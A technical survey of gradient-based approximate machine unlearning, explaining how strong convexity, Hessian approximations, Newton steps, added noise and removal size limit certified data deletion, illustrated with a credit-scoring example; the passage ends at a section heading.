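# Limits of approximate gradient-based machine unlearning: strong convexity, Hessian approximation and large data removals

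## What approximate unlearning tries to reproduce, and why curvature matters

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it, and outsiders can sometimes extract information about the training data from the model. Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, in certain circumstances, to have their data erased. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) cites an order in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both the data of users who had closed their accounts and the models derived from it. Model owners may also want to remove erroneous records or reduce bias, as *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri,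 Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) mentions.

### One deletion request

Suppose a lender has fitted a credit-scoring model to the records of 10,000 customers, and 100 of them withdraw their consent. Their 100 records are the forget set, and the other 9,900 are the retain set. If n is the number of training points and r is the number removed, the removal fraction r/n is 1%. The model's p adjustable numbers, called parameters, form the vector w.

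The lender could discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the 9,900 remaining records. The new model would not be trained on the forget set and could not retain anything from it, so this retrained model is the standard for judging every other method. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely language-model researchers use the word "unlearning", defines unlearning by how close the result is to the retrained model, for a precisely specified forget set. A chatbot that has learned to refuse questions about a subject does not meet this definition if its parameters still reflect the documents in the forget set.

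Retraining a small scoring model takes seconds, but retraining a large neural network can take weeks and cost millions of dollars, and the next deletion request may arrive a day later. Exact unlearning methods still require a result equivalent to retraining, but they reorganise training so that each deletion takes less computation. The best known, SISA, splits the data into shards and trains a separate sub-model on each, so that only the sub-models that saw the deleted points must be retrained. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) note in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that this saving disappears when the forget set is spread over most of the shards. Approximate unlearning gives up exact equality and updates the existing parameters to bring them close to those of the retrained model. This takes a fraction of the computation, but how close the parameters get is always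 an open question.

### Gradient, Hessian and the constants that describe them

Training minimises a loss. Let f(w, z) be the loss on a single data point z, with any penalty term included, and F(w) the average of f over all n points. The gradient ∇F(w) is the vector of first derivatives and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent starts somewhere and repeats the step

w ← w − η∇F(w),

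with a step size η, until the gradient is close to zero.

The Hessian ∇²F(w) is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. With one parameter, it is a single number, the curvature of the loss curve, which is large at the bottom of a narrow valley and close to zero where the curve is nearly flat. Unlearning theory relies on a few constants that limit how the gradient and the Hessian behave.

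A loss is strongly convex with constant µ > 0 if it curves upward by at least µ in every direction. Sekhari and colleagues state this as

f(w₁) ≥ f(w₂) + ∇f(w₂)·(w₁ − w₂) + (µ/2)‖w₁ − w₂‖²

for all pairs of parameter vectors. The loss then sits above a parabola and has exactly one minimum. It also follows that the gradients at two points differ by at least µ times the distance between the points, which is the form that matters below.

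Smoothness puts an upper limit on the curvature of a loss. A loss f is smooth with constant L if ‖∇f(w₁) − ∇f(w₂)‖ ≤ L‖w₁ − w₂‖ for all w₁ and w₂. If f is also strongly convex with constant µ, every eigenvalue of its Hessian (the curvature of f along one of the Hessian's principal directions) lies between µ and L.

The condition number, L/µ, is large when the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, which makes gradient descent slow. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) uses the standard result that, with step size 2/(L + µ), each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most (L − µ)/(L + µ). With a condition number of 10, that factor is about 0.82, and four steps are enough to halve the distance. With a condition number of 1,000, the factor is about 0.998, and halving the distance is guaranteed only after 347 steps.

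Finally, a loss has a Lipschitz Hessian with constant M if ‖∇²f(w₁) − ∇²f(w₂)‖ ≤ M‖w₁ − w₂‖. M bounds how fast the curvature changes as the parameters move. For a parabola, M is zero, so the curvature measured at one point is correct everywhere. The larger M is, the sooner that measurement can become inaccurate as the parameters move away from the point.

Strong convexity often has to be added to the loss. The loss of logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no predictions, is convex, but its curvature approaches zero where the model is very confident. Adding the penalty (µ/2)‖w‖² keeps the curvature at or above µ. Neel and colleagues explain that a heavier penalty makes the minimum less sensitive to individual points, but the minimum of the penalised loss fits the original problem less well. Neural networks generally have no such lower bound on curvature, since their losses are not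 convex and can have many minima.

### How far removal can move the minimum

Let ŵ be the minimizer of the loss on all n points and w′ the minimizer on the retain set. Unlearning has to close the distance between ŵ and w′, and we can bound that distance with a short argument.

At ŵ the gradients of all n points sum to zero, because ŵ is a minimum. The gradients of the retained points must therefore sum to minus the gradients of the removed ones. Averaged over the n − r retained points, the gradient of the retain-set loss at ŵ is

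g = −(1/(n − r)) Σ ∇f(ŵ, z), summed over the forget set.

If no single point has a gradient longer than G at ŵ, then ‖g‖ ≤ rG/(n − r). At w′ the retain-set gradient is zero. So between ŵ and w′ this gradient changes by exactly ‖g‖, and by strong convexity it must change by at least µ‖ŵ − w′‖. Putting the two together,

‖ŵ − w′‖ ≤ rG/(µ(n − r)).

This argument compares gradients. Sekhari and colleagues compare loss values instead and get a bound of 2rG/(µn), which is looser until half of the data has been removed. Neel and colleagues prove the same bound for a single deletion. The gradient version is also more practical because it requires G only at ŵ, where the lender can compute it.

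A one-parameter case, adapted from an example in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, shows that the bound can be exact. Suppose we have 10,000 coin flips, half recorded as 0 and half as 1, and the loss is (w − z)². The minimum is at the average, 0.5. The curvature is 2 everywhere, so µ = 2, and at 0.5 every point has a gradient of +1 or −1, so G = 1. If we remove 2,000 of the ones, the new average is 3,000/8,000 = 0.375, a shift of 0.125. The formula gives the same value, 2,000/(2 × 8,000) = 0.125. If the coin is fair, 0.375 is a worse estimate than 0.5. The retrained model is therefore a standard for fidelity to the remaining data, but a lopsided deletion can make it a poorer predictor.

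The same example shows how curvature helps. At w = 0.5 the retain-set gradient is 0.25. Dividing it by the curvature, 2, gives 0.125, which is exactly how far w must decrease to reach the retrained answer, so no retraining is needed. With p parameters, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of the Hessian. The loss may not be quadratic, however, and then the curvature at ŵ is only approximately right for the whole step. Inverting the Hessian also magnifies errors in flat directions. For example, if the true curvature is 0.001 but the method estimates 0.002, the step is half as long as it should be.

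In the lender example, let G = 1. The table gives the bound for two removals and two values of µ. The last column instead gives the typical (root-mean-square) length of g divided by µ when the lender draws the forget set at random. The removed gradients then mostly cancel, and their sum grows roughly with the square root of r.

| Points removed | Removal fraction | µ | Bound on the distance | Limit on the typical distance, random removal |
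|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.001 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 0.001 | 250 | 5.0 |

Removing 20% of the data instead of 1% makes the bound about 25 times larger, because the forget set grows while the retain set shrinks. Lowering µ by a factor of 100 makes the bound 100 times larger. Removing 1% of the data at µ = 0.001 could therefore move the minimum further than removing 20% at µ = 0.1.

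As the last column shows, an experiment that removes 20% of a dataset at random tests a much milder case than the worst one, by a factor of fifty in this example. Real deletion requests may not be random. Mercuri and colleagues observe that people may be more likely to ask for deletion once they know what a model has decided about them. The data of a hundred rejected loan applicants, for instance, could pull the parameters in much the same direction.

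### Replaying the training, or correcting its result

One family of approximate methods reruns all or the last part of training without the forget set, using states saved during the original run to avoid most of the computation. These states include parameters and, in some methods, gradients. DeltaGrad, which Wu and colleagues published in 2020, replays the run from saved parameters and gradients. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) describes a simpler scheme, which loads a checkpoint from before the end of training and continues from there on the retain set. Curvature matters in a DeltaGrad-style replay because the new run's parameters drift away from the original ones, so the saved gradients are slightly wrong and the method uses the Hessian to correct them.

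The other family of methods corrects the final parameters once and needs no record of the training path. *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a form of the influence estimate that multiplies the gradient of a removed point by the inverse Hessian of the full training loss. A Newton step uses the Hessian of the retain-set loss instead. Both are many-parameter versions of the division in the coin example. The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries, so researchers put effort into approximating it, since a model with 1,000 parameters has a Hessian with a million entries and a model with a million parameters has one with a trillion.

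Both families use more than the finished model and the forget set. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove that these two alone are not always enough to match the retrained model, because different datasets can produce the same model but require different results after the same deletion. For example, the datasets {0, 1} and {0, 0, 1, 1} both have an average of 0.5, but deleting a single 1 changes the average to 0 in the first and 1/3 in the second. An unlearning method therefore has to keep other information, such as the retain set, a Hessian or a log of the training run.

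### What a certificate promises

An unlearned model can be very close to the retrained model and still reveal the removed data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, describe a linear regression in which each training point has a feature that no other point shares. Training with a penalty on large weights gives that feature a weight of exactly zero if the point was absent and a non-zero weight if it was present. If an unlearning method shrinks the weight to 0.0001, it nearly matches the retrained model, but anyone who inspects the weight can still tell that the point was in the training data.

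Certified unlearning closes this hole by comparing probability distributions in place of single models. In the form that Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use, an unlearning algorithm U is (ε, δ)-certified for a training algorithm A if there is a reference algorithm B, which sees only the retain set, such that for every forget set and every set S of possible models

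Pr[U's output ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[B's output ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two outputs exchanged. U may use the trained model, the full data and the forget set. For ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of about 1.1, for ε = 1 by about 2.7. *Rewind-to-Delete* glosses ε as a limit on how much information about an individual anyone can extract from the model, and δ as the chance that this limit fails. Because the inequality covers every set S, it limits every possible test that an observer might run on the unlearned model.

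Papers differ in their choice of reference algorithm, B. Guo and colleagues use the training algorithm, run on the retain set, so they have to randomise the original training. Sekhari and colleagues compare with a model that is retrained and then run through the unlearning algorithm with an empty forget set, so the original training needs no noise.

Noise is what turns a small distance into a certificate. Suppose an unlearned and a retrained parameter vector lie at most Δ apart, and the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of both. Each becomes a cloud, and if the clouds are wide compared with the gap between their centres, a single draw says little about which cloud it came from. A lemma that Neel and colleagues use gives the exchange rate:

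ε = Δ²/(2σ²) + (Δ/σ)·√(2 ln(1/δ)).

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this requires σ to be about 4.9 times Δ. If the lender kept the old parameters ŵ and relied on noise alone, the bound of 0.10 for 100 deletions at µ = 0.1 would mean adding noise with σ of about 0.5 to every parameter. For 2,000 deletions, σ would be 12, which would probably ruin the model. Updating the parameters first to bring them closer to the retrained ones reduces Δ, and therefore the noise needed. But the proof requires a guaranteed limit on Δ, which the derivation above obtained from µ.

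This explains why most certified algorithms, according to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, require convexity, often strong convexity, or at least a unique minimum. In *SoK*, a survey of ways to keep data out of models, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) count 98 papers on approximate methods with no certificate, 14 with a certificate for convex losses and 11 with one for non-convex losses.

### Yardsticks and what they miss

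When no certificate exists, researchers evaluate unlearning empirically, most directly by measuring the distance between the unlearned and retrained parameters. This makes sense for a strongly convex loss because it has only one minimum. For neural networks, Hayes and colleagues object that nobody knows how small a distance is small enough. They add that reordering a network's neurons changes the parameter vector without changing what the network computes, and that two retrainings on identical data can end far apart because of random initialisation and data order.

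Accuracy on the removed data is easy to compute but also easy to misread. The lender's retrained model will still score most of the 100 departed customers correctly, because they resemble customers who stayed. The unlearned model should match the retrained model's accuracy, and if it does much worse on exactly those 100 people, it has overshot and may reveal who was removed. Even matching accuracy doesn't prove that the data has been forgotten. Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers trained partly on deliberately perturbed pictures and found models that seemed to have forgotten, judged by accuracy, but still leaked membership, in some cases more than before. They also searched for small changes to the weights that would restore performance on a removed class. Models unlearned by gradient ascent or an influence estimate responded very differently from the retrained baseline, but fine-tuned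 models did not.

Membership inference tests for leakage directly by having an attacker guess, given a model and a data point, whether the point was in the training set. For unlearning, the attacker must distinguish forgotten points from points the model never saw. If the unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, no attacker can do better than chance. But an attack may fail simply because it is weak. Hayes and colleagues compared attacks that apply one decision rule to all points with attacks that build a separate rule for each point from many unlearned and held-out models. On an image classifier and the language model PaLM 2, the separate rules reduced or eliminated the privacy protection that many methods had appeared to offer.

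Unlearning can also reduce privacy for people who did not ask for deletion. The same researchers found that, for two leading algorithms, unlearning increased leakage for more than half of the retained training points. The usual per-point test cannot detect this because, as *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out, it simulates only forgotten and unseen points. An observer with copies of the model from before and after a deletion can also compare them. Neel and colleagues stress that standard deletion guarantees do not cover this situation, even with perfect retraining.

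Sarmasarkar and colleagues used membership inference to check unlearning certificates. Their auditor divides a pool of data into batches, adds a random half of them to the training set, has the algorithm unlearn that half, and then guesses from the unlearned model which batches were included. If its success rate over many runs is above chance, that rate converts into a lower bound on ε, with a stated confidence. The auditor is a strong adversary that knows the initial weights and the order of the training data. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset and Shakespeare's text, two certified methods, Rewind-to-Delete and a form of noisy fine-tuning, yielded very small lower bounds, consistent with their proofs. Uncertified methods, including a Hessian-based one, often yielded lower bounds above 50. At ε = 50, the definition provides no meaningful protection because it allows probabilities to differ by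 a factor of more than 10²¹.

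## Removing data with one Newton step and added noise

In 2020, Guo and colleagues designed certified removal for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. The model owner adds noise once, during the original training, and answers each later deletion request with a single Newton step.

### Deriving the update

Sums are more convenient here than averages, so let R(w) be the loss summed over the n − r retained points. Near the old minimum ŵ, a quadratic approximates this loss:

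R(ŵ + d) ≈ R(ŵ) + ∇R(ŵ)·d + ½ dᵀH_R d,

where d is a change in the parameters and H_R is the Hessian of R at ŵ. The quadratic is lowest where its own gradient, ∇R(ŵ) + H_R d, equals zero. At ŵ the gradients of all n points cancel, so ∇R(ŵ) equals −s, where s is the sum of the forget-set gradients. Solving for d gives the Newton step:

w_NS = ŵ + H_R⁻¹ s.

The influence estimate comes from asking how the minimum starts to move when the forget set counts slightly less in training. Give each point in the forget set the weight 1 − t. At the minimum of the reweighted loss, the sum of all gradients minus t times the sum of the forget-set gradients is zero. Differentiating this condition at t = 0 shows that the minimum starts to move at the rate H_all⁻¹ s, where H_all is the Hessian summed over all n points. Extending that initial rate to t = 1, where the forget set has no weight left, gives

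w_IF = ŵ + H_all⁻¹ s.

The two formulas differ only in the Hessian. H_all still includes the forget set's curvature, which is absent from the retrained model's loss.

A least-squares example with one parameter shows the effect. Four points all have the input 2, with targets 2, 4, 6 and 12, and the loss on each is ½(2w − y)². The average target is 6, so ŵ = 3. Without the fourth point the average is 4 and retraining gives w = 2, a change of −1. At ŵ the gradient of the fourth point is 2 × (6 − 12) = −12, and every point has a curvature of 4. The Newton step divides −12 by the total curvature of the three remaining points, 12, giving exactly −1. The influence estimate divides by the total curvature of all four, 16, giving −0.75.

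With equal inputs and a squared loss, the influence estimate recovers a fraction 1 − r/n of the true change from removing r of n data points. It falls short by 1% when 1% of the data is removed and by 25% when a quarter is removed.

### When the influence estimate falls short

Because real inputs differ, one point among thousands can still supply much of the curvature in some direction. The point's leverage, h, measures this. In logistic regression, the influence estimate for one removed point is 1 − h times the Newton step, as Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) explain in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. Without a penalty, the leverages add up to p, so the average is p/n. With 2,048 parameters and 9,600 training points, the average leverage would be 0.21, and the influence estimate would miss about a fifth of the effect of removing a typical point.

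Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this on five datasets of images, emails and sounds. They trained logistic regressions with a light penalty on fixed numerical features, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the points, some at random and some in clusters, and retrained each time for comparison. The influence estimate typically predicted too small a change in test predictions and losses, while the Newton step stayed close to the retrained result. The gap widened when they shrank the dataset relative to the number of parameters. The gap closed under a strong penalty, which supplies most of the curvature and remains when points are removed.

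They also proposed a correction that takes less computation. It computes a separate Newton step for each removed point and adds the steps up, and it closely matched the full Newton step in their experiments. But it would hardly help in the equal-inputs example with a large dataset. If a quarter of 10,000 identical inputs were removed, it would still give about 75% of the true change, because each separate step accounts for the loss of only one point's curvature.

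The influence estimate takes less computation than a Newton step because one inverse of H_all serves every request, whereas a Newton step needs a new inverse for each forget set. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, estimate that forming and inverting a Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. This is feasible for a few thousand parameters.

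### Which Hessian certified removal uses

Guo and colleagues compute the Hessian on the retain set, so their update is a Newton step. Later papers present this update differently. *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2021) gives the retain-set formula but calls the method "Influence". *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) and *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) give the update with the Hessian of the full data.

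The choice of data for the Hessian affects the certificate as well as the accuracy. In the four-point example, the influence estimate ends at 2.25, where the gradients of the three remaining points sum to 3. The Newton step ends at 2, where they sum to zero. Marchant and colleagues restate a bound on this leftover gradient that is zero for any squared loss. The bound is correct for the Newton step, but it misses the whole error of the full-data update as they write it. Anyone implementing the method from a later description should therefore check which data enter the Hessian.

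### The gradient left after the step

The leftover gradient is called the gradient residual, and it is the quantity on which the certificate rests. Write d for the Newton step. Before the step, the retain-set gradient is −s, which equals −H_R d. Along the step, the gradient changes by H̄d, where H̄ is the average of the Hessian between the start and the end. The residual is therefore

u = (H̄ − H_R)d.

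If the loss is quadratic, the Hessian is the same everywhere and u is zero. Otherwise u depends on how much the curvature changes along the way. With the Lipschitz constant M for the Hessian of each point's loss, the average can differ from the starting Hessian by at most M(n − r)‖d‖/2. Strong convexity limits the length of the step to rG/(µ(n − r)), where G again bounds the gradient of a single point. Together,

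‖u‖ ≤ M r² G² / (2µ²(n − r)).

Guo and colleagues prove a bound with the same dependence on r, µ and n but a larger constant. Doubling the forget set roughly quadruples the bound, and so does halving µ. Dividing the bound on the residual by µ(n − r) gives a bound on the distance to the retrained parameters, with a third factor of 1/µ.

For the lender with 10,000 customers, take G = 1 and M = 0.1, which is about right for logistic regression when no input vector is longer than 1.

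| Points removed | µ | Distance bound before the step | Bound on the residual | Distance bound after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 5.1 | 0.005 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2,500 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 10 | 51,000 | 5,100 |

At µ = 0.1, the Newton step makes the guaranteed distance 20 times smaller for 100 deletions, but for 2,000 deletions it gives a worse guarantee than leaving the parameters alone. At µ = 0.001, the guarantee after the step is already useless for 100 deletions.

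These are worst-case figures, and actual errors are often far smaller. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, criticise earlier proofs for unrealistically requiring strong convexity across the whole parameter space, and instead use conditions that need to hold only near the Newton step. For logistic regression on Gaussian inputs, with r and p both well below √n, they prove that the error of the Newton step grows as rp/n² on average over random forget sets, up to logarithmic factors, and as (r² + rp)/n² for the worst forget set.

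Doubling the size of a small random deletion thus doubles the error instead of quadrupling it. For random forget sets, the gap between the two estimates exceeds the Newton error by a factor of about √(p/r) + √(r/p), again up to logarithms, so the Newton step is clearly better when the model has many more parameters than points to remove. However, the Gaussian inputs are a deliberately simple model, and a certificate has to hold for the forget set actually requested.

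### Hiding the residual in the training objective

The method hides the residual with noise. Before the original training, the model owner draws a random vector b, with independent Gaussian entries of standard deviation σ, and adds the term b·w to the summed loss. This term is linear in w, so it leaves every Hessian unchanged and the Newton step has the same form as before.

Suppose the update leaves a residual u. The updated parameters then exactly minimise the retain-set loss tilted by b − u instead of b. A lender who had retrained from scratch and drawn b − u would have obtained the same parameters. If u is short compared with σ, the draws b and b − u are almost equally likely, so as long as b stays secret, nobody who sees only the parameters can tell whether the lender updated the model or retrained it.

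Guo and colleagues turn this into an (ε, δ) certificate, which holds as long as

‖u‖ ≤ σε / √(2 ln(3/(2δ))).

The argument uses strong convexity because the retrained model must be the only minimum of its tilted loss. It also assumes that training reached the exact minimum. If training stopped short of it, the remaining gradient also counts towards the residual.

Noise reduces accuracy by moving the minimum of the loss. If the lender's model has 25 parameters and σ = 10, the vector b has a typical length of 50. The penalty at µ = 0.1 gives the summed loss a curvature of at least 1,000, so the tilt from b moves the minimum by at most about 0.05. A smaller µ enlarges the residual and also makes the noise more harmful, because the same tilt can move the minimum further.

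The length of the noise vector also grows with the square root of p. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) study generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, when p grows in proportion to n. They add the noise to the parameters after the update. They find that one Newton step is then not enough to remove even a single point, because noise large enough to hide the residual makes the predictions too inaccurate. Two steps are enough to remove a fixed number of points. The second step starts closer to the minimum and recomputes the Hessian there, so it leaves a much smaller residual.

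### A budget for successive requests

Deletion requests arrive over months, and the residuals add up. After each update, the model owner adds a bound on the new residual to a running total. If the total would exceed the limit in the certificate, the owner retrains from scratch on the remaining data with a fresh b and resets the total to zero.

With σ = 10, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the lender's budget is about 2.05. By the worst-case formula at µ = 0.1, removing 63 customers in one batch uses nearly all of it. Removing customers one at a time, with a new Hessian for each, would allow about 3,400 deletions, because the bound grows with the square of the batch size but only adds up across separate requests. This would require about 3,400 Hessian inversions. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compromise by splitting a large forget set into a few batches.

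In practice Guo and colleagues use a tighter bound, computed from the actual data after each step. Let X be the matrix of retained inputs and γ the Lipschitz constant of the second derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score. The charge for a step d is then

γ ‖X‖ ‖d‖ ‖Xd‖.

This avoids the worst-case assumptions about gradients and curvature. It charges little for a step that hardly changes the scores of the remaining customers.

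But it also makes the running time depend on whose data is deleted. Marchant and colleagues use this in an attack that increases computation. The attacker controls some user accounts and submits slightly altered records with unchanged labels, chosen so that deleting them later will raise the error bound enough to trigger full retraining. The attack doesn't break privacy, because the algorithm retrains whenever the certificate would fail, but unlearning may no longer save computation.

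Biased deletions can have a similar effect without an attacker. Guo and Cao observe that requests often come from one jurisdiction or concern one class of data, and argue that Newton-based methods then approximate retraining poorly and need too much noise. Their claim that existing methods rely on randomly selected deletions is too strong for certified removal on a convex model, because the bound on the residual covers any forget set. The certificate stays valid for a lopsided request, but the step is longer and uses up more of the budget, which leaves less for later removals.

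### The original experiments

Guo and colleagues first trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s in the MNIST dataset. The training set has 11,982 images of 784 pixels each. Removing an image took 0.04 seconds, compared with 15.6 seconds for training.

In one configuration, they set µ = 0.001 and σ = 10 and try to remove 1,000 images, about 8% of the training set. With the same G and M as for the lender, the worst-case formula gives a residual of up to about 4 for a single removal. That is twice the budget at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, so the certificate would not cover even one image. The experiment is feasible only because the data-dependent bound is much smaller.

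According to Marchant and colleagues' summary of the results across datasets, updates are about three orders of magnitude faster than retraining, and up to 10,000 can be made before retraining becomes necessary, with a small drop in accuracy. A larger σ or a heavier penalty allows more removals but lowers accuracy.

### Linear classifiers on fixed features

A linear classifier on raw pixels is a weak model for most image tasks. To do better while keeping the proof, Guo and colleagues passed each input through a pretrained neural network, used the network's internal output as features, and trained only a linear classifier on them. For photographs of scenes from the LSUN dataset, a removal took 0.48 seconds, while training the classifier took 124 seconds. They did the same for sentences from film reviews, using a public language model.

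The guarantee carries over because a deletion request changes only the weights of the final classifier, not those of the network. The loss may be far from convex in the network's weights, but it is still a logistic regression loss in the classifier's weights, and the penalty makes it strongly convex. In the proof, the features serve as the input data, and the model owner scales them to a length of at most 1. The Hessian also stays small, with about four million entries for 2,048 features and two classes, however many weights the network has.

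All of this assumes that the feature network was not trained on the forget set. Suppose the lender had trained it on the same 10,000 customers. After 100 of them leave, certified removal makes the final classifier nearly indistinguishable from one retrained on the old features, but full retraining would also have produced a different network and different features.

In an extreme case, the old network might have learned a feature that responds only to one departed customer's record. Anyone who can inspect the network could find that feature, even if the classifier gave it no weight. The certificate doesn't cover this, because both models it compares contain the same network. Using a public network avoids the problem for the lender's own customers, but not for people whose data trained the public network.

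Guo and colleagues also tested a way to certify removal when the features are trained on the private data. They trained the network on the SVHN dataset of house numbers with differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training so that no single record can change the distribution of the result by much. The ε for the whole model is then the sum of the network's ε and the classifier's ε. A removal took 0.27 seconds, compared with 1.5 hours for training.

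The guarantee weakens as more records are removed. Differential privacy protects a single record, and for a group, ε grows in proportion to the number of records. If the network has ε = 0.1 for one record, its share rises to 10 after 100 deletions, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 22,000. In this setting, the network rather than the classifier's residual limits how many points the model owner can remove under the certificate. Retraining only the classifier would not restore the guarantee, because its features would still come from the same network. Applying the Newton step to all the network's weights would update the features too, but the loss would no longer be convex, so the proof above would not apply.

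## How many points a proof can cover

An owner can certify any removal by adding enough noise, but that much noise may make the model inaccurate. Sekhari and colleagues therefore define an algorithm's deletion capacity as the largest number of points, r, that it can remove while keeping its (ε, δ) certificate and an expected test loss within 0.01 of the lowest achievable. Test loss is the average loss on new data from the same population as the training data. The definition covers the case where an adversary sees the whole training set and picks the worst r points to remove.

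### A limit for every algorithm

Suppose one coin lands heads 60% of the time and another 40%, and someone flips each 10,000 times. The first gives about 6,000 heads and 4,000 tails, and the second about 4,000 heads and 6,000 tails. If an adversary deletes 2,000 heads from the first record and 2,000 tails from the second, both records have about 4,000 heads and 4,000 tails left. Retraining then produces the same estimate for both coins, which is off by at least 0.1 for at least one of them. With the loss (w − z)², the excess test loss is the square of the error, so when an adversary can remove about 20% of the data, even retraining can't guarantee an excess test loss below 0.01.

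Sekhari and colleagues prove more generally that, for ε = 1 and a small δ, there is a strongly convex loss for which no certified algorithm has a capacity above cn, where c is a constant below 1. Access to the retain set doesn't help, because the certificate requires the output to resemble the output of an algorithm run without the deleted points. If the owner tolerates an excess test loss of α instead of 0.01, the coin calculation gives a limit of 2n√α.

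### How the number of parameters enters

The simplest way to certify removals is to train with differential privacy and then ignore the requests. Since nothing moves the parameters towards the retrained ones, the noise has to hide the whole distance between the two, which is proportional to r/n. The noise in each coordinate is then proportional to r/(nε), and a vector of p such entries is √p times as long. If the test loss can bear only a fixed length of noise, the capacity is of the order

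nε / √(p ln(e^ε/δ)).

Sekhari and colleagues instead take one Newton step on the retain-set loss and add noise afterwards. They prove that the distance left after the step is at most 2MG²r²/(µ³n²), so the noise has to hide only something of order (r/n)². This gives a capacity of at least the order

n√ε / (p ln(1/δ))^(1/4).

Both capacities grow in proportion to n. If p becomes 10,000 times larger, the first shrinks by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. The constant in front of the second formula depends on µ. Halving µ makes the distance bound eight times larger, which cuts the second capacity by a factor of about 2.8.

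Methods that do not use the forget set cannot avoid the √p in the first formula. For some strongly convex losses, they cannot remove even one point if n is below the order of √p/ε. The Newton formula covers only one algorithm, and Sekhari and colleagues left open whether another could do better. Their algorithm saves storage because the owner does not need to keep the retain set. It stores the p² entries of the full Hessian and subtracts the forget set's contribution when a request arrives.

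The influence estimate has a capacity of the same order. It misses a fraction of about r/n of a step whose length is also proportional to r/n, so the additional error is again of order (r/n)². Suriyakumar and Wilson prove this in *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* and extend the method to penalties that are not smooth, such as those that set many weights to exactly zero. They tested it on a model that tells handwritten 3s from 8s, deleting 5,000 images one after another, about 40% of the training set. Reusing one inverse Hessian was about 2,000 times faster than computing a new Newton step for each image, with little loss of accuracy. However, they fixed the noise variance at 0.01, and their bound on the remaining distance exceeds ten million with a penalty of 0.001 and the lender's values of G and M. The experiment therefore demonstrates speed and accuracy but not a certified removal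 of 40%.

Suriyakumar and Wilson also prove that these guarantees can fail if the owner used the removed data to tune the training settings. Suppose the lender tried several values of µ, tested each on held-out customers and chose 0.1. Without the 100 customers who left, the same procedure might have chosen 0.01. The retrained model would then minimise a different loss, and an update based on the old loss would approach the wrong minimum.

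### Minimising again on the retain set

The Newton capacity falls with p because a single step leaves an error that the noise must cover. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, remove this error by running gradient descent on the retain set, starting from the old parameters. They shrink the noise variance in each coordinate in proportion to 1/p, which keeps the length of the noise vector constant. Gradient descent then has to get closer to the minimum, but the number of steps this takes grows only with the logarithm of p.

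The resulting capacity is at least of order n√α, whatever the number of parameters, which answers the question Sekhari and colleagues left open. The limit in the coin example is also proportional to n√α, so another algorithm could improve on this capacity by at most a constant factor. According to Allouah and colleagues, the gradient-descent method Neel and colleagues proposed in 2020 has the same capacity.

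Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* that the original proof by Allouah and colleagues treated the gradient of the test loss as zero at the minimum of the training loss, where it generally isn't. They derive a corrected bound that matches retraining. Allouah and colleagues have since repaired their proof, and only numerical constants in the statement changed.

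These capacities concern what Allouah and colleagues call in-distribution removal, where the whole training set is sampled from the test population and the adversary distorts that sample by choosing which points to delete. In out-of-distribution removal, only the retain set is sampled from the test population, and the forget set can contain anything, such as corrupted records. Deleting the forget set usually improves the model in this case, so test loss hardly limits r.

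Out-of-distribution removal can take a lot of computation, however. If a corrupted value of one billion enters a dataset of 10,000 values near zero, it moves the average to about 100,000. To remove that value, gradient descent starts from this average, very far from the retrained answer. Allouah and colleagues prove that a single point can make this slower than retraining from scratch. This requires a loss with unbounded gradients, such as the squared error on unrestricted data. In the lender's logistic regression, no gradient is longer than G, so one customer can move the minimum only slightly.

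Their remedy changes the original training. At each step, and separately for each parameter, the owner discards the r largest and r smallest gradient entries and averages the rest. A few extreme records then have little influence on the trained model, which makes it a good starting point for unlearning. The proof requires a removal fraction of at most 1/3 and at most 12µ/(5(L − µ)). This allows about 27% of the data to be removed when the condition number is 10, but only 0.24% when it is 1,000. The owner must also decide how much to trim before knowing how many people will ask for deletion.

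Allouah and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic linear regression with 1,000 points. They shifted the labels of 1, 100 or 450 points and then removed those points. Unlearning could take ten times as long after ordinary training as after trimmed training. The theorem does not cover the largest removal, which was 45% of the data.

### The lowest test loss under a certificate

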